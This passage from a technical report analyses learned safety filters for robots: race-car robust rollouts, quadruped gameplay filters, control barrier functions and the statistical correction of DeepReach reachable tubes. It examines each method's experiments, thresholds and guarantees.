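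Such a step has several possible causes. The critic may have given a positive value to a state that no controller could save. The state may have been recoverable for the best controller but not for the fallback. The filter may also have acted too late, because it judges the current state, while the rollout filters simulate the planner's action first. With a threshold of zero and ten decisions per second, even a perfect critic can hand over one step after the last safe moment, and at 2 m/s the car travels 20 cm in that step. This delay may be one reason why the simulated match did better in these runs even though it misjudges many states. Hsu and colleagues do not sort the crashes by cause, but one could easily do so by looking up $V^*$ on the grid at the moment the fallback took over.

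The 6% crash rate is also compatible with the critic's low false-safe rate. The error rates weight every grid cell equally, but a filtered car visits some cells more often than others. The planner drives the car towards danger until the critic's value falls too low, so runs often pass close to the edge of the region the critic approves, where its errors are concentrated.

A threshold of 0.05 removed the crashes. As in the braking example, a constant threshold works if it exceeds the critic's overestimate of the fallback in every state the car reaches, and here it also has to make up for the delay. Hsu and colleagues found 0.05 by hand, and the value is specific to this car, this disturbance and probably this planner, since a different task policy may take the car to different states. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for instance, recommends training the task policy with the safety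 filter already in place. Such a policy may learn to visit states that the critic overrates if they are good for the task, and a threshold tuned with another policy may then be too low.

The simulated match runs the fallback itself, so it cannot overrate the fallback the way the critic does. Its crashes must come from disturbances that the simulated adversary fails to find or from failures after the simulation ends. It came close to the exact filter both in safety and in how rarely it intervened, and the same laboratory later used this idea to build a filter for walking robots. Hsu and colleagues wrote on their ISAACS poster that the two filters without a guarantee "can fail, but rarely do!"

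If the starting states are a random sample of their kind, zero crashes in 395 runs are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.8%. The selection also excludes every starting state from which the fallback fails, which is at least a tenth of the safe set. From those states, handing control to the fallback leads to a crash that the best controller would have avoided, and none of the table's percentages include these cases.

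### The robust rollout, step by step

In a simulated match between the two networks, a fallback that is worse than it could be makes the car crash more often and the filter intervene more than necessary. A suboptimal adversary is more dangerous, because the simulated car survives where the real one might crash. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned fallback in the robust rollout filter, as an "untrusted oracle", but replace the learned adversary with the set of all disturbances within the bound.

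At every decision, the filter first simulates the car without any disturbance. It applies the task policy's proposed action once and then lets the fallback drive for $H$ steps:

$$\bar x_1 = f(x, u_{\text{task}}), \qquad \bar x_{k+1} = f(\bar x_k, \mu(\bar x_k)) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, H$$

This gives a planned trajectory $\bar x_k$ and planned actions $\bar u_k = \mu(\bar x_k)$.

Real disturbances will push the car off the plan. The fallback network could react to them, but it offers no guarantee that its reactions bring the car back, and it might steer the car further away. The filter instead computes a tracking controller, which applies the planned action plus a correction proportional to the deviation:

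$$u_k = \bar u_k + K_k\,(x_k - \bar x_k)$$

To find the matrices $K_k$, it approximates the car's motion near the plan with linear equations and applies the linear–quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances the size of deviations against the size of corrections.

Since everything is now linear, the filter can compute every deviation that the disturbance could cause. The set of possible deviations after $k$ steps is $R_k$, and the planned state plus this set is a forward-reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at that time. The sets grow according to

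$$R_1 = B_0 D, \qquad R_{k+1} = A_k R_k \oplus B_k D \oplus E_k$$

Here $D$ is the set of permitted disturbances, and $B_k$ maps a disturbance to a change of state. $A_k$ describes how an existing deviation changes when the tracking controller is active. $E_k$ is a box that bounds the error of the linear approximation. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

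The car's sideways position alone shows why tracking is necessary. A push of 0.1 m/s moves the car 1 cm per step. Without correction, the deviation can reach 50 cm in either direction after 50 steps. A car in the middle of the road has only 50 cm to spare on each side, so the filter would reject almost every action, even on an empty road. If the tracking controller removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, $A_k$ is 0.8 and the deviation never exceeds 5 cm.

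Finally, the filter checks the plan. It enlarges each forward-reachable set by the car's outline and tests whether the result overlaps an obstacle or the edge of the road. It also tests whether the planned action plus the largest possible correction stays within the motors' limits. If the fallback already steers as hard as it can, the plan has no room for corrections and fails this test unless the filter weakens them, which makes the deviations grow.

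If the plan passes, the filter applies the task policy's action and stores the plan. If it fails, the filter follows the last stored plan with its tracking controller. (The paper's formula for this case contains only the correction, but the check shows that the planned action belongs there too.)

The certificate therefore covers the tracking controller, not the fallback network, which only proposes the trajectory. The critic plays no role. In the braking example, the car at 11 metres and 10 m/s had a positive $V^*$, but a plan based on the fallback's gentle braking reaches the wall after about 1.6 seconds. A robust rollout with a long enough horizon would reject any action leading to that state.

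The drawback is frequent intervention. Hsu and colleagues describe the filter as moderately conservative and found that it intervened about as often as the critic filter with the threshold of 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later put the frequency at five times that of the exact filter and called the added conservativeness significant. A different tracking controller might reduce this conservativeness. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) presents a filter that also starts from a learned policy's trajectory, but chooses the feedback at run time to make the worst case among all disturbed trajectories as good as possible. The linear–quadratic regulator, by contrast, keeps deviations small in general and ignores where the obstacles are.

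### How long the guarantee lasts

The paper's theorem applies when the starting state passes the check with the fallback's action in place of the task policy's. It guarantees only that the filter will keep the car out of the failure set for at least $H+1$ steps, or 5.1 seconds with $H = 50$, under any disturbance within the bound.

This proof relies on the stored plan, whereas the proof for the exact filter needed a safe state after every step. Whenever a check succeeds, the plan covers the next $H+1$ states under every permitted disturbance. If all later checks fail, the car follows that plan to its end. If one succeeds, the filter stores a new plan and the count starts again.

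The horizon has to be long enough to include the accidents that matter. In the braking example, a one-second simulation from 11 metres would end with the car still moving and 3 metres from the wall, so the filter would accept the action. In the race-car test, the robust rollout also reached 100% only with a long enough horizon.

The guarantee can be extended to unlimited time with a terminal set, which is a set of non-failure states in which some known controller can keep the car forever despite the disturbance. The filter then accepts a plan only if the whole forward-reachable set lies inside the terminal set at some step, after which the known controller can take over permanently. Nguyen and colleagues use a stable stance as the terminal set for their walking robots. Standing still would not work for this car, because the modeled disturbance can push even a parked car sideways at 10 cm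 per second, and steering has no effect without forward motion. A better candidate would be a clear stretch of road with a controller that keeps driving down the middle. Hsu and colleagues describe the terminal-set condition but do not specify a terminal set for the car.

The robot must be able to stay in the terminal set, as a later experiment with simulated racing illustrates. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three learned filters for one-tenth-scale cars over 1,000 races each. A filter trained only to avoid failure was safe in 98.2% of the races. A filter trained to reach a target without failing on the way was safe in only 56.8%. A third filter, whose training also required the car to stay in the target, was safe in 98.0%, and the car overtook its opponents far more often than with either of the others. The value of reaching a target does not depend on what happens after arrival,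 which probably explains much of the difference.

The implemented robust rollout also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem assumes boxes $E_k$ that provably contain the linearisation error, but in the experiment Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% in each dimension. At 1 m/s on a straight stretch, a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6°) makes the linear approximation wrong by 5 mm per second in the forward direction, which uses up the entire 5%. The tracking controller may keep heading errors below that, but the paper doesn't prove it. The 100% safe rate is therefore an experimental result for a filter close to the one in the theorem.

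The filter rule's last branch applies when no valid plan is left, either because the task policy has proposed unacceptable actions for $H$ steps in a row or because the start itself fails the check. The filter then runs the fallback network without any check, so safety depends on $V^\mu$ again, and the car may be in a state from which the network fails. Hsu and colleagues do not report how often the filter reached this branch in their tests. Because the rule checks only the actions the task policy proposes, a policy that keeps steering at an obstacle for five seconds can cause the filter to reach this branch, where the guarantee no longer holds. The filter could postpone reaching it by applying the same check to the fallback's own action while following a stored plan, and storing a new plan whenever that check succeeds.

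## Walking robots: simulating the fallback before each action

Unlike the race car, a four-legged robot can lower its torso, plant its feet and wait. A simple controller can hold this stance even while someone pulls at the robot. Nguyen and colleagues used this to build the gameplay filter, which simulates its fallback policy before each decision. They tested it on two commercial robots, the Spirit S40 from Ghost Robotics and the Go2 from Unitree.

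Their model of each robot has 36 state variables: 6 for the position and orientation of the torso, 12 for the joint angles, and 18 for the corresponding velocities. They had no exact solution to compare the filter against, so they could judge it only by counting how often the robot fell.

### One simulated match per decision

The robot has fallen if any part of it other than a foot touches the ground. The safety margin is the smaller of two values, the height of the lowest torso corner minus 10 cm and the height of the lowest knee minus 5 cm. The disturbance is a force of up to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, applied to any point of the torso in any direction. It represents pushes, tugs and errors in the robot model.

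The fallback, the adversary and the critic train together in a physics simulator, as in ISAACS. According to the project page by Nguyen and colleagues, training updates a single critic but keeps a leaderboard of the most effective past actors.

Before each action, the filter copies the walking robot's current state into the same simulator. The simulated robot takes the task policy's proposed action and then follows the learned fallback, and the learned adversary pushes it throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within $H$ steps without falling, the filter lets the real robot take the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over on the real robot.

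The critic is used only to train the actor, not to make this decision. A critic that overrates some states may produce a poor actor, but the simulation will then show that actor falling, and the filter will intervene earlier.

### Reaching a stance and holding it

The match is a reach–avoid test, meaning that the robot has to reach a target set and avoid the failure set on the way. The target set contains stances with all four feet on the ground, a lowered torso and almost no movement. A target margin $\ell(x)$ is zero or more exactly when the robot is in such a stance. The score of a simulated trajectory $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_H$ is

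$$J = \max_{\tau \le H}\ \min\{\, \ell(x_\tau),\ \min_{s \le \tau} g(x_s) \,\}$$

For each step $\tau$, the expression in braces is at least zero only if the robot is in the target set at that step and has not failed before. Taking the maximum over $\tau$ selects the best moment of arrival. What the learned actor would do after that doesn't matter, because a separate controller then holds the stance.

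This is why we can learn something about all later time from a simulation of a few seconds. When the filter passes an action, the simulation has shown that the fallback can bring the robot from the next state into the stance. If the filter rejects the next proposal, the fallback does this, and the robot can then stand for as long as necessary. If the filter passes the next proposal, a new simulation has found a new way into the stance. Nguyen and colleagues also switch the robot on in the stance, so that it has somewhere safe to return to from the start.

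The argument requires an accurate simulator, a simulated adversary that is the worst possible one for this fallback, and a robot that can hold the stance. There is good evidence for the last requirement, because the controller that holds the stance on the real S40 withstood pulls of 140 to 174 newtons, about three times the design limit.

The racing and walking-robot experiments in *Winning a Won Game* both showed that reaching a target safely does not ensure staying safe afterward. In the walking experiment, a simulated Go2 had to jump across a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. With a filter that required only a safe arrival, the robot crossed in 87.4% of 1,000 episodes but avoided failure in only 63.4%, and it often failed because it landed badly. A second filter first learned which states on the far side would allow the robot to remain safe, and counted only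 those as the target. With this filter, the robot avoided failure in 86.9% of the episodes.

When the simulation is too short, an avoid-only test, which checks only whether the robot falls within $H$ steps, can accept unsafe actions, while the reach–avoid test can reject safe ones. For the braking car at 11 metres and 10 m/s, a one-second avoid-only test misses the crash. A reach–avoid test whose target is a stopped car rejects the action, but it also rejects every speed above about 4 m/s on an empty road, because the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and cannot stop a faster car within a second.

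Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in simulation when they varied the horizon. With the reach–avoid test, the filter kept the robot safe in 100% of runs at every horizon, even at $H = 10$ (a tenth of a second), though it intervened more often at shorter horizons. With the avoid-only test, violations increased as the horizon shrank, and at short horizons the robot failed more often than with no filter. They attribute the failures to accidents just beyond the horizon. That explains why the filter gives little protection, but not why the robot does worse with it than without it. Perhaps a fallback that takes over just before a fall upsets the gait further.

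With a long horizon, the reach–avoid test is only slightly stricter than a test for avoiding falls, since almost any robot that can avoid falling can also eventually stop. Training with the target also improved the fallback. On the real robot, a fallback trained only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped over almost immediately. The reach–avoid version withstood pulls of 100 to 150 newtons, while a controller trained with the same goal but random forces instead of an adversary withstood 43 to 72.

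### Deciding while the robot keeps walking

A match of 300 steps covers three seconds of motion, and the robot cannot pause while the computer simulates it. The simulation ran on one processor core of a separate computer, which the robot called over a wireless link about 3.5 times per second. The wireless round trip accounted for about 70% of the delay.

The filter therefore decides in blocks of $L = 10$ steps. A simulation that starts at step 0 determines which policy controls the robot from step 10 to step 19, one that starts at step 10 does the same for steps 20 to 29, and so on. The task policy may now act for a whole block before the filter can intervene, so the simulated match has to include ten steps of the task policy before the fallback takes over. If a tug starts just after a simulation has begun, the filter may not respond for almost two blocks. In principle, the simulated adversary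 covers this case because it also pushes during those steps.

At 100 steps per second, a block lasts 0.1 seconds, but 3.5 calls per second leave almost 0.3 seconds between decisions. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which matters because a tug has more time to act on the robot when decisions are further apart.

### Tugs and rough ground

In the hardware tests, Nguyen and colleagues had the S40 walk to a goal under a hand-made controller. In one test, a person tugged at the robot with a rope that measured the force. In the other, the robot crossed a small course with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high. They compared the gameplay filter with a critic filter that used the same trained networks and a threshold from a parameter sweep.

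| S40 hardware test | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugging: tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugging: tugs withstood, up to about 55 N | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Tugging: lowest peak force in a run with a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Tugging: time steps with intervention | 17% | 10% | – |
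| Rough ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Rough ground: time steps with intervention | 19% | 22% | – |
| Rough ground: average time to goal | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

With the gameplay filter, the robot never fell when the tugs stayed below 50 newtons, the force it had trained for, but with the critic filter it fell at 40 newtons. The robot took about the same time to reach the goal under tugging with either filter (26.3 and 26.8 seconds), although the gameplay filter intervened more often.

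Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can pull a rope exactly the same way twice, so these numbers allow only a rough comparison. The samples are also small. Two equally good filters would differ by three or more safe runs out of ten in about a quarter of such experiments, so the 7 against 4 result is weak evidence by itself. The difference on rough ground is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce it about one time in thirty. There the critic filter did no better than no filter, though it intervened in more than a fifth of the time steps and doubled the time to the goal.

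The success on rough ground is surprising, because the simulator contained only flat ground and the robot had no camera. A fallback prepared for 50-newton pushes can probably also cope with a foam mound, as long as it takes over in time. The critic may have done worse because it had to evaluate states unlike those in its training, or because it had last evaluated a different actor from the one on the robot, since one critic served many actors.

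On the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues compared the gameplay filter with the manufacturer's own walking controller. Both kept the robot safe in all five runs with tugs within the limit. Over all ten runs, some with much stronger tugs, the robot stayed up in eight with the filter and in seven with the manufacturer's controller, which is practically a tie. When the task policy used with the filter ran alone, the robot fell in every run.

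### Adversaries trained to break each controller

A person with a rope is not a worst-case opponent, so for a harder test Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each controller, solely to make that controller fail. Each controller then played 1,000 simulated games against every adversary, always from the same 1,000 starting states. The table gives the share of games without a failure.

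| Controller | Adversary trained against the fallback | Against the task policy | Against the gameplay filter | Against the critic filter | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fallback alone | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Task policy alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Gameplay filter | 0.42 | 0.35 | **0.03** | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Critic filter | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.10 | **0.44** | 0.86 |

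The gameplay filter was safe in 3% of the games against its own adversary, whereas the critic filter was safe in 44% against its own. Averaged over the four trained adversaries, both filters were safe in 31% of the games, so simulating the fallback had no overall advantage over using the critic in this test.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these numbers to the robustness of the gameplay filter. They argue that its adversary had to find exceptionally strong attacks, which then worked against every controller. The adversary trained against the gameplay filter is indeed the most dangerous one in every row. But trained adversaries can also miss strong attacks, as the one trained specifically against the critic filter did. It left that filter safe in 44% of the games, although other attacks reduced this to 10%. The adversary inside the gameplay filter is trained in a similar way, so it can miss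 attacks too.

The third column also shows the effect of such a miss. Against the strongest adversary, the learned fallback alone was safe in 17% of the games and the gameplay filter in 3%. Both started from the same states, so in at least 14% of the games the robot failed under the filter but would have stayed safe if the learned fallback had been in control throughout. Part of the difference may come from the stance controller, which the filter uses and the learned fallback alone does not. The rest must come from actions that the filter allowed because its simulated adversary did not find the attack that the real one then used.

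These results are consistent with the 100% in the horizon study, which evidently used a milder test. In the stress test, the gameplay filter stayed below 90% even when the forces were purely random. Some of the 1,000 starting states may have been ones from which no controller could avoid failure.

### One opponent or all of them

Nguyen and colleagues prefer the simulation to the critic because they know where the simulation's errors can come from. The simulation uses the same fallback network as the robot, so only the adversary and the simulator can be wrong. If the simulated robot falls, some permitted disturbance defeats the fallback, at least in the simulator. They conclude that the filter never raises a false alarm. This is true only relative to that fallback, since a better one might have recovered. The conclusion also doesn't apply to matches in which the robot stays on its feet but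 fails to reach the stance in time, which the filter also rejects.

A successful match is weaker evidence because it tests only one sequence of pushes, and the learned adversary may not have found the worst one. On the race car, such matches missed 12% of the states from which the fallback fails. Simulator errors weaken the evidence further. Training, the filter's matches and the stress test all used the same simulator, so none of them would reveal an error in how it models a foot's grip, for example. The 50-newton force is meant to cover such errors, but a push on the torso can imitate only some of them.

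Forward-reachable sets would handle the adversary because they cover every disturbance within the bound, but on the race car they made the filter intervene far more often. They would probably be worse for a walking robot. A foot that lands slightly early changes the motion abruptly, so a linear approximation around a planned trajectory soon becomes inaccurate, and a set large enough to contain the error would soon include states where the robot falls. An intermediate method simulates many random disturbance sequences. It gives a statistical guarantee only if the designer knows how likely each disturbance is, and in the stress test random forces were much easier to withstand than forces chosen by the adversary.

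The gameplay filter makes the opposite tradeoff. It intervenes rarely enough for the robot to walk, but has no guarantee against disturbances its adversary didn't find. Nguyen and colleagues write that it is "not a method that should be placed in sole charge" of a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

### A critic that corrects actions

Simulating a 300-step match takes a lot of computation, whereas a critic needs only a few network evaluations. Later work from the same group went back to using the critic at run time, with better training and a gentler way of intervening.

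The training method is MAGICS, by Wang and colleagues. Ordinary actor–critic training treats the critic as fixed when it updates the actor, although the critic will change in response. MAGICS calculates this response and includes it in the update. This requires second derivatives with respect to the network weights, and Wang and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation. In their tests, which included a real quadruped with 36 state variables, the resulting controllers consistently outperformed those of the leading earlier method.

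The gentler intervention comes from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Their filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that does not use up too much of the safety value in one step:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_d Q(x,u,d) \ \ge\ \beta(V(x))$$

Here the critic also takes the disturbance $d$ as an input, and $\beta$ sets how much of the current value the robot must keep. For example, $\beta(V) = 0.9\,V$ lets the value fall by at most 10% per step.

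The braking car shows why this can help with a fallback shortfall. Suppose the critic is exactly $V^*$ and assumes braking at 5 m/s², but the car can manage only 4. With a threshold of zero, the car hit the wall from 10 m/s. With $\beta(V) = 0.9\,V$ and ten decisions per second, the filter starts to slow the car 20 metres from the wall instead of 10 and never requires more than about 3.8 m/s², so the car stops in time even though the critic overestimates its braking. From 20 m/s, however, the rule requires more than 4 m/s², and the shortfall matters again.

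Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Go2 under forces of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials with a critic filter that switches to the fallback at a threshold of zero and 16% without a filter. They attribute the switching filter's poor result to last-minute interventions, which leave no room for errors in the networks, and to rapid switching between the two policies.

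The test was easier than the number suggests, because the filter could predict each push exactly. Evaluating $\min_d$ exactly would take too long, so a network trained to find the worst disturbance supplies $d$. The adversary trained with the fallback was unsuitable because it had learned to attack only the fallback's actions, while this filter applies many others. Oh and colleagues trained it further against a variety of controllers, then used the same network as the opponent in the test. In the stress test of the gameplay filter, by contrast, the opponent was new to the filter. Oh and colleagues suggest gameplay simulations as a later check on their own filter.

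*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines the two methods for robots that compete with each other. Two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a fallback and a critic with MAGICS, using an opponent that only tries to cause failures, and then train the task policy with the filter already in place.

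The filter first uses the critic to evaluate the proposed action. If the critic approves it, the robot takes it. If not, the filter adjusts the action in a fixed number of small steps, looking for a nearby one that the critic approves. The fallback runs only if this search fails, and nothing then checks whether the fallback will succeed. The filter runs on the robot's own computer 50 times per second.

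In 31,200 simulated games per method, the filtered robot won 76.5% and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. Adding the same filter to four task policies trained without it raised their safe rates to between 84% and 92%, but their win rates changed little because those policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. In ten trials per role against a human opponent, the robot was safe in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender.

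A perfect filter would have kept the robot safe in every game that started in its safe set. The failures in the remaining 10% could come from a critic that overrates the safety of some states, a fallback that cannot keep the robot safe, or a search that stops at a bad action, and the study does not separate these causes. Some violations may also be collisions that the opponent caused, although the filter is supposed to withstand a hostile opponent. The accompanying theorem, that filtering need not make a robot easier to beat, assumes perfect filters. The study leaves open how much of this result holds when the filter makes errors.

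### Moving the feet instead of switching policies

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to avoid danger instead of relying on a single fallback, which offers only one. The robot, again a Go2, walks with a learned policy that turns desired foot positions into joint movements. The filter simulates the next five planned footsteps, about 150 simulation steps, with a full physics model. If the simulated robot hits an obstacle, the filter tries hundreds of variations of the footsteps and combines the best ones into a new plan. The same walking policy carries out this plan, so the simulation again includes the controller that will run on the robot.

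*Shield-Loco* has a learned value function, but it is not a safety critic like those in the earlier designs. It estimates the sum of future rewards and penalties after the fifth footstep, and it only helps to rank the plans. A plan can therefore end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable if the value function rates that state highly. Training may encourage this because the data come from the best 30% of the simulated plans, so the function probably learns how well things go after a good plan rather than a typical one.

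In practice it had little effect on safety. When Shirwatkar and colleagues added it to one version of their optimiser, the robot kept closer to the planned footsteps, but time in contact with an obstacle went from 30.3 steps to 31.6, a difference well within the noise. Longer simulations and better searches did not reliably help either. In another version, doubling the search rounds from three to six reduced unsafe plans from 9.1 to 6.5 per episode, but time in contact with obstacles rose from 28.6 steps to 45.8. The search took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26, and the robot had moved by the time the plan was ready.

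Most of the remaining contacts happened between planned footsteps, when a leg swung into an obstacle or the policy took an extra step. The planned foot positions were safe, but the policy did not always follow them. The filter also needs to know the position and shape of every obstacle in advance, and it does not guarantee safety. All runs on the real robot were successful. Unlike the reach–avoid test, the filter does not need a set of states where the robot can stay safe, which Shirwatkar and colleagues consider very hard to describe for walking in general. Without such a set, a safe simulation of five footsteps does not guarantee that the sixth will be safe.

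## Neural reachable tubes: correcting the value estimate by testing its policy

The gameplay filter simulates its fallback before every action. A designer can also run many simulations once, before the robot goes into use, and use the results to set a critic filter's threshold. Researchers developed this method for DeepReach, which learns the safety value from an equation instead of by trial and error.

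### Learning the value from its equation

In continuous time, let $f(x,u)$ be the rate at which the state changes, and let $V^*(x,t)$ be the lowest safety margin between time $t$ and a final time $T$ when every action is the best one. This value satisfies

$$\min\{\, \partial_t V^* + \max_u \nabla V^* \cdot f(x,u),\ \ g(x) - V^* \,\} = 0, \qquad V^*(x,T) = g(x)$$

If the worst moment is still to come, the value stays constant along the best trajectory, so the first term is zero. If the worst moment is now, the value equals the current margin, so the second term is zero.

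*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trained a network $\hat V(x,t)$ to satisfy this equation. The training program draws about 65,000 random states and times, computes how far the left-hand side is from zero, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. It starts at the final time, where the value is $g$, and works backwards. Training took 20 hours for a collision problem with three vehicles and nine state variables. The states with $\hat V(x,0) \le 0$ form a neural reachable tube, the network's estimate of where failure within $T$ seconds is unavoidable.

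DeepReach has no actor. Its fallback policy takes the action that raises the learned value fastest:

$$\mu(x,t) = \arg\max_u \nabla \hat V(x,t) \cdot f(x,u)$$

In most mechanical systems the action enters $f$ linearly, so the best action is usually an extreme one, and the sign of a gradient determines which extreme. For the braking car, the policy brakes fully if $\hat V$ falls with speed and accelerates fully if $\hat V$ rises with speed. A small local error in the learned values can reverse the sign of that slope, and the policy then does the opposite of what it should. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions inside the network because the usual alternatives represented gradients poorly, but they expected some error to remain and offered no guarantee.

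### One number for both errors

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned value by testing the policy derived from it. Let $V^\mu(x)$ be the lowest margin over $T$ seconds when $\mu$ drives from $x$, and write $\hat V(x)$ for $\hat V(x,0)$. The correction is the highest learned value among all states from which the policy fails:

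$$\delta = \max_x \{\, \hat V(x) : V^\mu(x) \le 0 \,\}$$

A margin of exactly zero counts as a failure. Only states with $\hat V(x) > \delta$ count as safe. The proof is that if the policy failed from one of those states, $\delta$ would have been higher.

From a failing state $V^\mu(x)$ is zero or negative, and therefore

$$\hat V(x) \ \le\ \hat V(x) - V^\mu(x) \ =\ \text{critic error} + \text{fallback shortfall}.$$

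So $\delta$ is never larger than the largest sum of the two errors, and computing it doesn't require measuring them separately or knowing $V^*$. It also does not count errors that leave the state safe, such as when the network predicts a margin of 3 and the policy achieves 1.

If a critic filter uses $\delta$ as its threshold, every action it passes leads to a state from which the fallback keeps the robot safe for $T$ seconds. As with the race car's stored plans, the guarantee starts at the last accepted action and expires after $T$ seconds unless the robot has reached a state where it can stay safe.

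The guarantee applies only to a particular value function paired with a particular policy. For the braking car with a perfect critic and speeds up to 20 m/s, $\delta$ equals the largest fallback shortfall, which is 10 metres.

If the brakes wear down until the car can decelerate at only 3 m/s², the critic is unchanged but $\delta$ rises to about 27 metres, so a threshold of 10 would no longer be safe.

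### One bad region

Like any constant threshold, $\delta$ has to be large enough for the worst state, so the braking car gets a correction of 10 metres even at 5 m/s, where 0.6 metres would be enough. Among states with speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 60 metres, a threshold of 10 metres keeps 85% of those from which the fallback can stop. Using one correction for speeds up to 10 m/s (2.5 metres) and another for higher speeds (10 metres) raises the share to 93%.

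Lin and Bansal produced the same effect on purpose. They trained a network for a car that drives at 0.6 m/s and has to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m, but stopped after 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. The correction was 0.37 m, more than the radius of the obstacle. Most of the network's errors occurred near a single heading, but the correction enlarged the unsafe region at every heading.

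To reduce this waste, they trained a second network to predict the policy's outcome from each state, sorted the states into ten groups by that prediction, and computed a separate $\delta$ for each group. This enlarged the safe set by 35%. The second network does not have to be accurate, because it only determines which states share a correction. With a properly trained value network, the single correction was −0.0016, negative because the network was slightly pessimistic, so the corrected safe set was larger than the learned one.

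### Estimating the correction from simulations

Finding the exact $\delta$ would require a search over every state. Lin and Bansal estimate it as follows:

1. Draw $N$ random states from those whose learned value exceeds the current $\delta$. The first round draws from all states.
2. Simulate the derived policy from each one for $T$ seconds.
3. If any simulation fails, raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the failures and start again with new states.
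4. If none fails, stop.

The designer chooses the share $p$ of failing states to tolerate and the probability $\eta$ that the result is wrong because of an unlucky sample. The required sample size is

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2}{p}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $\eta = 10^{-16}$, this gives 75,683 simulations per round. If more than 0.1% of the remaining states failed, the probability of drawing 75,683 states without hitting a failure would be below $0.999^{75{,}683}$, or about $10^{-33}$. The procedure usually stops after three or four rounds, and each round adds another chance of missing the failures, but the probability is too small for this to matter in practice.

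In the problem with three cars and nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Lin and Bansal then drew a million new states from the remaining set, and about five of them were unsafe.

### Tolerating a few failures

The first method stops only when a whole round contains no failure, so one rare failing state with a high learned value can shrink the safe set a great deal. More simulations make this worse, since they find more such states. In a follow-up, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, let the designer keep some failures and pay for them with a weaker bound. The designer fixes a level $\delta$, draws $N$ states above it and counts the $k$ simulations that fail. The bound on the failing share is the smallest $p$ with

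$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} \ \le\ \eta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true share were $p$.

In the three-car problem, allowing no failures in the sample gave a safe set covering 56% of the state space, with an assurance that 99.999% of the set is safe. Allowing failures enlarged the set to 81% of the state space but lowered the assurance to 99.974%, with $\eta = 10^{-16}$ in both cases. The set grew by almost half, while the permitted share of failing states rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. Whether this is a good trade depends on where the failing states are, which can't be determined from the bound.

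Lin and Bansal also derived the result from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its errors on new data. In this version, the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. In one sample, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. They proved that the two derivations give the same bound.

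If too many simulations fail, no choice of $\delta$ helps. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding two no-go zones, no part of the learned safe set reached 99.99%. Lin and Bansal then retrained the value network on simulated outcomes of the derived policy, with a heavy penalty for overestimates, and recovered a safe set covering 19% of the state space. The retrained network estimates $V^\mu$ for the old policy, so the robot still needs the old network to compute its actions.

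### Which value the bound concerns

Later work has adopted this procedure as a standard final step. In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues describe the general approach as testing the learned value and its policy together in simulation, treating the pair as a black box.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, also use the size of the corrected set to compare training methods. They add approximate values from a planner to DeepReach's training, then correct every network to 99.9% safety. For a one-tenth-scale racing car with seven state variables, plain DeepReach had no safe set left after correction, while the new method kept 76% of the state space with $\delta = 0.12$. For a 13-variable drone, the share rose from 71% to 94%.

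*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to a value that combines safety with task cost. With 300,000 simulations per problem, the corrections were 0, 0.04 and 0.09 for systems with 2, 8 and 20 state variables (in this report's sign convention).

All of these methods simulate the derived policy, but their theorems mostly concern the best achievable value. The main theorem in Lin and Bansal's first paper and the bounds in Feng and colleagues and Tayal and colleagues all limit the share of states with $V^* \le 0$. A bound on the share with $V^\mu \le 0$ is stronger, because $V^\mu$ never exceeds $V^*$. In a set of states that only the best braking can save, no state has $V^* \le 0$, but the fallback would crash from every one of them.

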